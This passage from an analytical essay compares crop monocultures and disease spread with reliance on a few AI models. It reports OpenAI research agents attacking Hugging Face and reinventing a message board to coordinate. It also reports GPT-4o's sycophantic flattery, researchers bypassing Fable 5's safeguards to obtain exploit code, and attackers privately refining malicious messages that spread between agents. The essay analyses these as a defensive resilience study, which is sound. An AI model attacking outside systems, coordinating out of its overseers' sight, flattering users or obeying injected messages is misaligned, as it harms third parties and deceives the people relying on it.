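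The agents' shared tendency to look for one another also persisted after the messages were gone. OpenAI says it erased a board that agents had used in June when it replaced the software store on 6 July. Two days later, agents in the new runs had started two more. The agent that started the main one didn't know about the other, which was about five hours older. Copies of these models could apparently reinvent the message board when they had similar problems and tools, whereas a field cleared of blight can't create the pathogen again. Breaking contact between agents would stop the messages from spreading but wouldn't remove the tendency.

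### Evolved triggers and designed ones

Race T, a fungal strain whose toxin harmed cms-T corn, had to arise and then reach the crop. The fungus could not identify the corn's weakness and design a toxin for it.

Pathogens partly make up for this with numbers. A blighted potato leaf produces so many spores that even rare mutations have many chances to arise. But a spore that almost infects a plant usually dies without passing on whatever helped it get that far.

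An attacker who wants to mislead a company's agents can get access to the same base model, test messages on it privately, and keep improving the ones that nearly work. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 percent after 5,000. The attacker can then send the successful message to many agents at once, whenever they choose.

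This makes a widely used model more exposed than a widely planted crop, at least where attackers can test freely. A company that runs its model on its own servers may notice thousands of suspicious attempts, but a developer can't watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. An attack that works in private testing may still fail against agents with other instructions, filters and tools.

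In the Hugging Face attack, messages drew agents in, and those agents also improved the methods and recruited others. Crops have no equivalent, since a plant infected with blight doesn't help the pathogen find better ways to infect its neighbours. The attack didn't depend on chance mutations, and no outside attacker designed the messages.

### Worms, market cascades and bad news

Wang and Saxena compare agents that infect one another to computer worms, and connect both to market cascades, in which harm spreads through prices even if nobody has compromised the agents. A false headline spreads more simply, because it can reach every agent directly from one source.

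| | What reaches the next plant, computer or agent | Does it pass on a copy? | Would cutting contact between them stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late blight | Spores | Yes | Yes |
| Computer worm | Program code | Yes | Yes |
| Agent worm | Text or files containing instructions | Yes, if the agent obeys | Yes |
| Market cascade | A lower price | No, but its own sale may lower the price again | Only if it also stopped them reacting to the price |
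| False headline | The headline, from a common source | No | No |

Wang and Saxena tested the last two cases. They gave three language models a shareholding and a fake headline, and all three sold all their shares. The models also sold after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

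This is a common-cause failure, like a frost, so R does not apply. In a second test, with no attacker, 400 agents running a model that sold when prices fell traded in a market already in decline. The crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 percent as sales prompted more sales. This is closer to contagion, although the agents did not pass on messages or copies of anything.

The automatic trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with the headline. Two other controls removed both effects: an order freeze that took effect without waiting for the model to respond, and strict loss limits that the model couldn't override.

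## How fast can a failing variety or model be found and replaced?

An order freeze can stop a market crash, but it leaves the faulty model in place. Someone still has to notice the fault, find its cause and switch to a better model. US corn growers had enough resistant seed about two years after scientists identified the cause of the blight. Banana exporters took more than half a century to give up the Gros Michel variety. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update within about five days of starting to release it. If companies can always change models that quickly, Mike Gunderloy's objection that computers are not potatoes looks much stronger.

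### What slowed the farmers down

| | Irish potato | Gros Michel banana | US corn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Weeks, in 1845 | Unknown; growers reported the wilt in Central America in about 1890 | About a year, from 1968 to 1969 |
| Time to identify the cause | Over 15 years | Almost 30 years, to the proof in 1919 that the disease was infectious | About two years, to the summer of 1970 |
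| Resistant replacement | None in Europe | Cavendish, recommended by 1910 | The same hybrids with normal cytoplasm |
| What people had meanwhile | Very little, for the Irish poor | Fresh land for the companies, other food for their customers | Reserves and other grains |

Botanists did not settle the cause of the 1840s potato rot until the early 1860s, when Anton de Bary showed by experiment that it was the water mould. Many people in the 1840s had blamed the wet weather. Knowing the cause sooner would have done little to help Irish farmers, because they had no resistant potato to plant.

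Corn recovered fastest partly because most farmers bought new seed every spring, since grain saved from a hybrid field grows into uneven and usually poorer plants. A change at the seed companies could therefore reach most of the country's fields after one cycle of seed production, which is how long Pataky says the solution took. The Pioneer scientist Terry Williams told Shike that the companies sold seed for about $20 a bag on thin margins before the blight, and afterwards had to pay for detasseling and more winter production.

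A banana plantation is much harder to change. The same underground stem sends up new fruiting shoots for years, so a grower who switches cultivar has to dig up plants that may still be profitable. Growers couldn't replant with healthy Gros Michel because the soil was contaminated, and switching to the resistant Cavendish required new packing facilities.

Food reserves explain much of the difference in suffering between the 1970 US corn blight and the Irish potato famine. The US government could release stored corn, but potatoes rot within a year, so those from a good harvest in 1844 could not be eaten in 1846.

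### Withdrawals and pauses at AI companies

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

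OpenAI did all this before it fully understood the fault. It initially judged that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI only had to know that the new version was worse than the old one, which it still had, whereas corn breeders had to identify the cytoplasm as the cause before they could choose safe seed.

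Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for much longer, although it hadn't failed in the ordinary sense. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

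All of Anthropic's models except those two stayed available throughout, but they weren't a full substitute for everyone. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders wanted the government to reverse the ban. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much around it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be a far better test of dependence.

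OpenAI was slower to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which it recognised eleven days after the attack began. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI began investigating an attack on its own software store on 19 July and, on 20 July, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

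OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It says it restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused some training for two weeks. The large training run it had held back for longer restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI, 39 days after the company recognised its part in the attack. Work on customer products continued, Fortune reported, so customers had nothing to replace. These dates are therefore evidence of how long a company may need to make its research safer, which can be much longer than it takes to restore an old model.

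### Hosted models and downloaded ones

GPT-4o and Fable 5 were hosted models. Customers sent requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the developer could change or withdraw the model for everyone. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights and run them. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to use it, but can't delete the copies they already have. Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o episode, in remarks published by Marketing AI Institute, that nobody could have rolled the model back if it had been open source.

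Hosted models are like hybrid seed in this respect, and downloaded models are more like saved tubers. Farmers who in 1971 planted grain saved from a cms-T field still had the vulnerable cytoplasm, regardless of what seed companies were selling by then.

Suppose 10,000 organisations run a downloaded model with a serious flaw, and each week a tenth of those still using it switch to a corrected version. After ten weeks, about 3,500 would still be running the flawed one. The weekly rate is invented, but the Slammer worm spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed an available patch, so it is plausible that some organisations would keep using the flawed model for a long time.

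Once a company has downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so the company can't lose access to it that way. The June order couldn't have removed a model already on a company's own computers. A firm that mainly uses a hosted model could therefore keep a downloaded one in reserve, much as a country stores grain, provided it tests the reserve regularly and has enough computing power to run it.

Replacing either kind of model leaves in place the notes and files that the old copies saved, so the new model may read a malicious instruction in them. But files are far easier to search and erase than contaminated soil is to disinfect.

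### Does speed make the crop warning obsolete?

Fast replacement weakens one part of the warning. Irish farmers suffered repeated crop failures because they had nothing better to plant, but a company with a sound alternative model should rarely have to endure the same fault for years.

Replacing a faulty model does much less to limit harm that happens quickly. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 20 payments an hour, and a new fault sends 1 percent of the payments to the wrong account, or 2,000 an hour. If the company takes five days to restore the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the agents make 240,000 wrong payments. If an alarm sounds after 30 minutes and the company replaces the model 24 hours later, they make 49,000. If the company stops the agents as soon as the alarm sounds, they make 1,000.

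Stopping the agents therefore matters more here than replacing them. Farmers couldn't switch off a crop in July and restart it when the danger had passed. A company can stop its agents, but only if it can manage without them for a while. A company that uses agents to send invoices can usually tolerate a delay, but a hospital that relied on agents to order medicines might judge it safer to leave a slightly faulty model running.

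According to SmarterX, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, using about 20 percent as much computing power for monitoring as the monitored models use to run. That would be much faster than eleven days, but still too slow to prevent the damage done in 16 minutes by the fake press release about Emulex, or to catch the Slammer worm in its first ten minutes.

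A developer has to notice a fault before it can replace the model. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. GPT-4o's sycophancy also got through OpenAI's checks. The company's standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

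Some faults would be harder to notice than either of these. Users could see that ChatGPT had started flattering them, and Hugging Face could see that somebody was in its systems. But an employer whose agent wrongly rejects one good job applicant in 50 sees no sign of the error, because it never learns how that applicant would have done. Such a fault could go unnoticed for years, even if the developer could replace the model within a day of learning about it.

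The replacement may also have the same weakness. Cavendish bananas, for example, were as uniform as the Gros Michel bananas they replaced. Something similar happened with Fable 5. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code.

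Anthropic described the work as routine cyberdefence, and it had a commercial interest in showing that Fable 5 was no worse than its rivals. But if the behaviour was dangerous, switching to one of those models wouldn't have removed the danger. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities. Opus may well refuse some of those requests, but its answers need testing too.

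Central control also has a risk: a bad change can reach everyone as fast as a good one. OpenAI finished releasing its faulty GPT-4o update in two days. Releasing updates gradually, as Hammond and colleagues recommend, helps only if somebody measures the right thing in the early stages. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group, and went ahead with the release partly because that group approved of it.

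Repairs can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, a modest problem that affects all of Fable 5's users at once. OpenAI spread its rollback over about 24 hours partly to avoid introducing new problems, so some of the delay was a sensible precaution. In 1971, seed companies risked moving too fast when they sold new resistant hybrids without the usual long testing.

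### Drills and records

A company could test how well it would cope with losing its main model by switching the model off for a day without warning the staff who depend on it. It should record how much work gets done, how many errors the fallback makes and how long the backlog takes to clear. A firm that normally processes 1,000 invoices a day but manages only 600 during the test would have 400 left over. If it can process 100 extra a day, it would need four days to clear them.

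Developers could run such drills with customers who agree to take part. One drill should remove every model from a single provider. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's customers could move to another of its models, so the episode didn't test what they would do if none were available. Another drill should leave the main model running but introduce a harmless fault, such as a small, reversible bias in how it sorts test documents, and time how long people take to notice. Developers shouldn't announce the fault, because a drill that starts with an announcement measures only how fast people can switch.

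For every real withdrawal, developers could also publish when the fault began, when anybody first recorded a sign of it, when someone understood that sign, when the affected copies stopped and when a tested replacement was running. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o gives most of these times, but not the number of people the fault harmed, which would be harder to find out. For open-weight models, the most useful figure would be the share of users still running a flawed version after a month, though a developer could only estimate it.

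The 1971 Corn Blight Watch Experiment is a good agricultural precedent for keeping records before anyone knows how bad a season will be. It collected observations from sample areas across the Corn Belt every two weeks. Observers could grade a field's blight on a six-stage scale, so the records covered mild infections as well as ruined crops. Bauer calls the observations the most comprehensive and quantitative of the blight that year. They showed that in late August the fungus was still spreading but had caused little severe damage, and they showed where that damage was.

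## Does mixing varieties or models protect, and at what cost?

Many Midwestern farmers planted blends of susceptible and resistant corn in 1971 because there wasn't enough resistant seed. In *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, the plant pathologists Sumner and Littrell report an experiment on blends in Georgia. They grew cms-T corn and corn with normal cytoplasm together in different proportions, and deliberately infected some of the cms-T plants. Yield losses rose in direct proportion to the share of cms-T plants.

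Replacing half the susceptible plants therefore halved the loss. A farmer could have got much the same result by planting the two kinds in separate fields, because a cms-T plant in a blend apparently lost as much as one surrounded by other cms-T plants. The plots may have been a hard test of blending, since they contained infected plants from the start and race T spread very fast. The fungus also survived in the debris of every blend, though less abundantly than in pure cms-T debris.

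### Rows of rice in Yunnan

Some rice farmers in the Chinese province of Yunnan grew traditional varieties in a band around paddies of hybrid rice, and the traditional plants seemed to suffer less from rice blast, a fungal disease. The plant pathologist Zhu Youyong began a trial of the idea in 1998, according to *Feet of clay* (2007), a blog post whose author heard about it from him.

In the trial, farmers planted rows of tall glutinous rice, which is susceptible to blast, among rows of a shorter, resistant hybrid. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, whose scientists took part, reports that mixing made blast 94 percent less severe and raised the yield of the glutinous rice by 89 percent. The 94 percent probably refers to the glutinous rice alone, since the hybrid had much less disease to begin with. If so, the resistant plants protected their susceptible neighbours,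 which apparently did not happen in Georgia.

Less disease may not explain the whole increase in yield. The tall glutinous plants may also have caught more light among shorter ones, according to a summary of the trial by ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network. Farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two-year trial, which saved them money. But some other combinations of varieties the researchers identified didn't control blast.

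The area planted with mixtures grew from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002. This growth is decent evidence that farmers found mixing worthwhile. The blogger thought it could only mean that the method worked, but glutinous rice was also highly valued, so farmers had a reason to grow it besides protecting their crop.

The Yunnan result is unusually good. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of crops, animals and other hosts. In 55 crop studies, mixtures had 42 to 51 percent less disease than single varieties, depending on how the researchers weighted the results. In experiments on other hosts, diversity reduced parasites by about 20 percent. Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent relationship between diversity and parasites.

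Gibson and Nguyen had expected crops to benefit most. Breeders often know which cultivars resist which disease, so they can choose which ones to mix. In the wild, parasites may also make their hosts more diverse by killing the most common types, so a heavily infected population can be diverse.

Even among crops, the benefits of mixing vary. An earlier analysis of wheat stem rust, which Gibson and Nguyen cite, found 28 percent less disease in mixtures on average, but some mixtures had more disease than single varieties. Across many crops, mixtures yield only about 2 to 4 percent more on average. The yield advantage is larger where disease is common, so a farmer may gain very little in a year with little disease.

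### Why mixtures slow a disease, and when they fail

A mixture puts susceptible plants further apart. *Mix and manage*, a study of wheat blast, notes that the density of spores falls exponentially with distance from their source. If the density halved with every metre (an invented rate), a plant four metres from a diseased one would receive an eighth as many spores as a plant one metre away. Resistant plants in between also intercept spores that might otherwise land on a susceptible plant.

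How the varieties differ also matters. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* notes that the Yunnan trial mixed two subspecies of rice, japonica and indica, which have contrasting immune systems. Blast fungi that specialise in one subspecies are less able to attack the other. The paper suggests that this partly explains the trial's success. If so, two varieties of the same subspecies might have protected each other less.

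Mixing can fail for several reasons:

- **The varieties share a susceptibility.** No mixture of the potatoes commonly grown in Ireland in 1845 would have contained a resistant one.
- **The pathogen adapts to all of them.** In *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment*, researchers found two rice varieties with different kinds of partial resistance to blast and thought that mixing them should work in theory. They still wanted to test whether the fungus could evolve a form that overcomes both.
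- **Another disease takes advantage.** In the wheat blast study, mixtures had less blast on average but tended to have more symptoms of a leaf blight.
- **Nothing is spreading.** Mixing varieties with different disease resistance doesn't help against frost if they all flower in the same week.

### A message in a mixed population

The same reasoning applies to a malicious message that passes between AI agents. Suppose each message reaches ten agents that all run the same model, and 30 percent of them follow it and pass it on. Then R = 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the outbreak grows quickly.

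Now suppose that only a quarter of the readers run the affected model and the rest are immune:

R = 10 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

The outbreak dies out. But if the message also works on the other models 10 percent of the time, then

R = 10 × (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 1.5

and the outbreak grows again. That 10 percent is the cross-model success, meaning how often an input that defeats one model also defeats a different one. The table gives R for other mixtures, still with ten readers and a 30 percent success rate on the affected model.

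| Share of readers on the affected model | Cross-model success 0% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

When a quarter of readers run the affected model, the outbreak continues if messages succeed against just over 3 percent of readers on other models. If they succeed against 10 percent, no mixture that includes the affected model brings R below 1. Mixing also does little to stop an outbreak when each message has many readers. On a board where a thousand agents read each message, R would fall only from 300 to 75 if three-quarters of them were immune.

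These figures assume that every message reaches a random mixture of agents. In practice, four companies might each run a different model, and their agents might mostly read messages from within the same company. R inside the affected company would then still be 3, but the outbreak would probably not spread to the other three companies.

Farmers have a similar choice between mixing varieties within a field and planting a different variety in each field. A chapter in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) cites models of insect pests in which mixing within a crop could help but a patchwork of crops might not. Nobody had verified those models, and unlike spores, insects choose where to go.

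### Do different models count as different varieties?

Models with different brand names don't necessarily protect each other, so the protection has to be tested. The best test would be to send the same hostile messages to agents on many models and count how many follow them and pass them on. The Tencent experiment comes fairly close. In it, one model's unfinished harmful work led models from other developers to do harm in at least 40 percent of scenarios. That is far above 3 percent, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would also pass a message on.

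There is much more evidence about ordinary mistakes. The study of more than 350 models that Gradient Institute cited is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and usually more choices per question, such pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random.

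Some models with different names were almost interchangeable. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A company that bought both to protect against mistakes would have gained little protection, much as a farmer would have by buying two cms-T hybrids in 1970.

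Buying from different developers helped only slightly, since sharing a developer raised the agreement rate among the 71 models by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. The researchers' regression implies that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 percent of the questions they both missed, compared with 60 percent for two average models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be increasingly alike.

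Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such results depend on what the researchers count as independent. Suppose two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Both models get every easy question right, and each gets 60 percent of the hard ones right, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 20 percent of all questions. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 4 percent, but they are both wrong on 8 percent. They seem to fail together twice as often as expected, but the difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

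Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two collections, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The researchers also found a problem with their correction. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake shared by all the models looks like a hard question, and the measurement works worst when the models really are alike. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the correction made them appear almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right.

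This dispute matters for explaining why models fail together, but less for deciding whether to rely on a second one. In the example, a company that uses the second model as a backup will find both wrong on 8 percent of questions, whatever the reason. Irish potatoes shared no single quirk that other potatoes lacked, but they were no safer to plant together for it. A buyer can learn more from the raw rate at which models fail together on the kind of task they will do.

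It would help to predict that rate before anything goes wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this by comparing how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed pairs of answers with ordinary file-compression software. Texts that share many patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Two answers that each shrink to 100 bytes might take 120 bytes together if they are similar and 190 if they aren't. Tieman and Markou adjusted the result to reflect the order of the characters, not merely which characters each model used.

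They then compared pairs of models on ten unrelated benchmarks and found that pairs that wrote more differently were modestly less likely to share failures. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between writing difference and shared failure averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failures beyond chance were about half as common among the pairs that wrote most differently as among those that wrote most alike. Similarity in the meaning of the answers alone barely predicted shared failure.

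A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between pairs, so this method can't show that two models are safe to combine, though it could help a company choose which pairs to test first. The benchmarks contained questions with known answers, not messages written to take control of an agent. Two models that make different mistakes in mathematics might still follow the same malicious message.

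### What a mixture costs

Mixing models usually means giving some of the work to a worse one. Suppose three models make mistakes on 5, 8 and 10 percent of invoices. A company that processes 100,000 invoices a day with the best model gets 5,000 wrong. If it divides the work equally among all three, it gets about 7,700 wrong.

In return, the company gets smaller disasters. Suppose each model also has one day a year when it gets every invoice wrong. With one model, the company has one day with 100,000 mistakes, while with three it has three days when a third of its invoices are wrong. The total number of invoices spoiled on those days is about the same, but the mixture adds nearly a million ordinary mistakes over the year. The mixture is worth having only if one very bad day does far more harm than three moderately bad ones. That could easily be true of a country's hospitals, but probably not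 of a firm that can correct its invoices the following week.

The company could avoid much of this loss by choosing three excellent models, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that excellent models are the most likely to make the same mistakes. A buyer may therefore have to choose between accuracy and variety. Schneier doubted that two or three options were much better than one even for operating systems, which didn't become more alike simply because they improved.

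Each model also needs its own security tests, and an attacker may need to fool only one model. If a malicious message fools three models 2, 5 and 20 percent of the time, an attacker has a 2 percent chance per attempt against a company that uses only the first. If the company adds the other two, the attacker can target an agent that fails 20 percent of the time. Keeping the weaker models away from bank accounts and other sensitive tools would limit the damage, but fewer agents could then do the sensitive work.

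Developers could try to build models that fail separately, but this has drawbacks too. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied several models learning from the same data. Sometimes a model fails because of random choices made during training, and retraining it with different random choices can produce a model that gets the answer right. In other cases the data contain nothing about the kind of person or problem involved, so every model trained on those data may fail.

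Suppose 1 percent of qualified loan applicants belong to an unusual group. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and all the models trained on it may then reject the group's members. With 500 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases collecting more data is unavoidable, although the amount needed grows fairly slowly as the acceptable risk of a shared failure falls.

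Growers also gave up diversity for practical savings. Cms-T spared seed companies the work of detasseling, and the Gros Michel let banana exporters design their ships, railways and shops around one tough fruit. Varieties mixed within a field need to ripen at about the same time so that farmers can harvest them together, and somebody may have to sort the grain. In Yunnan this was easy because farmers harvested by hand. Elsewhere, few wheat farmers mix varieties and advisory services don't encourage it, according to *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures*.

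Japanese rice growers avoided much of this cost. Koshihikari is a rice variety valued for its taste. Breeders developed a set of lines that keep its eating quality but differ in their resistance to blast, and in 2005 farmers in Niigata Prefecture planted a mixture of them on 94,000 hectares. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scheme's managers monitored which forms of the blast fungus were present and changed the seed mixture to match.

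The equivalent for AI agents would be to keep one good base model and vary whatever an attack depends on, much as Birman and Schneider proposed for operating systems. For example, companies could use different filters on incoming messages and replace a filter once attackers learned to get past it. This would be cheaper than running several models, but it wouldn't help if the flaw was in the weights and the filters missed the input that triggered it. The Niigata growers also knew which gene made each line resistant to blast, while developers often can't say why one model resists a message that fools another.

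### Several models in one

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one that everyone uses. In one version of their hiring simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, all the firms used the average of the separate algorithms' scores. This version produced the best hires, with a small advantage over firms using separate algorithms and a larger one over all firms using a single ordinary algorithm.

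The average does well because independent errors partly cancel. In the simulation, each algorithm's estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten such estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 0.16. When each firm uses its own algorithm, the same ten estimates exist across the firms, but each decision uses only one.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such a combined algorithm. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another searches their social media. The combined algorithm would have to do both for every applicant, and the second source might add too little information to justify its cost.

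The simplest way to mix AI models would be to have three models read each incoming message and act on it only if at least two agreed. If a malicious message fools each model 10 percent of the time, and the models fail independently, it fools at least two of them 2.8 percent of the time. If all three always fail together, the rate stays at 10 percent. Either way, the company pays to run three models instead of one.

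Having one model check another's work uses fewer resources than a vote, but it also depends on the models making independent errors. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves. When both made the same mistake, the marker accepted the wrong answer as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the marker's own developer or family.

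A combined system would also become a new monoculture if every company bought the same one. An attacker who found a message that fooled two of its three models could use it against every company. Companies could reduce this risk by combining different sets of models, but each would then have to test its own combination instead of sharing the cost.
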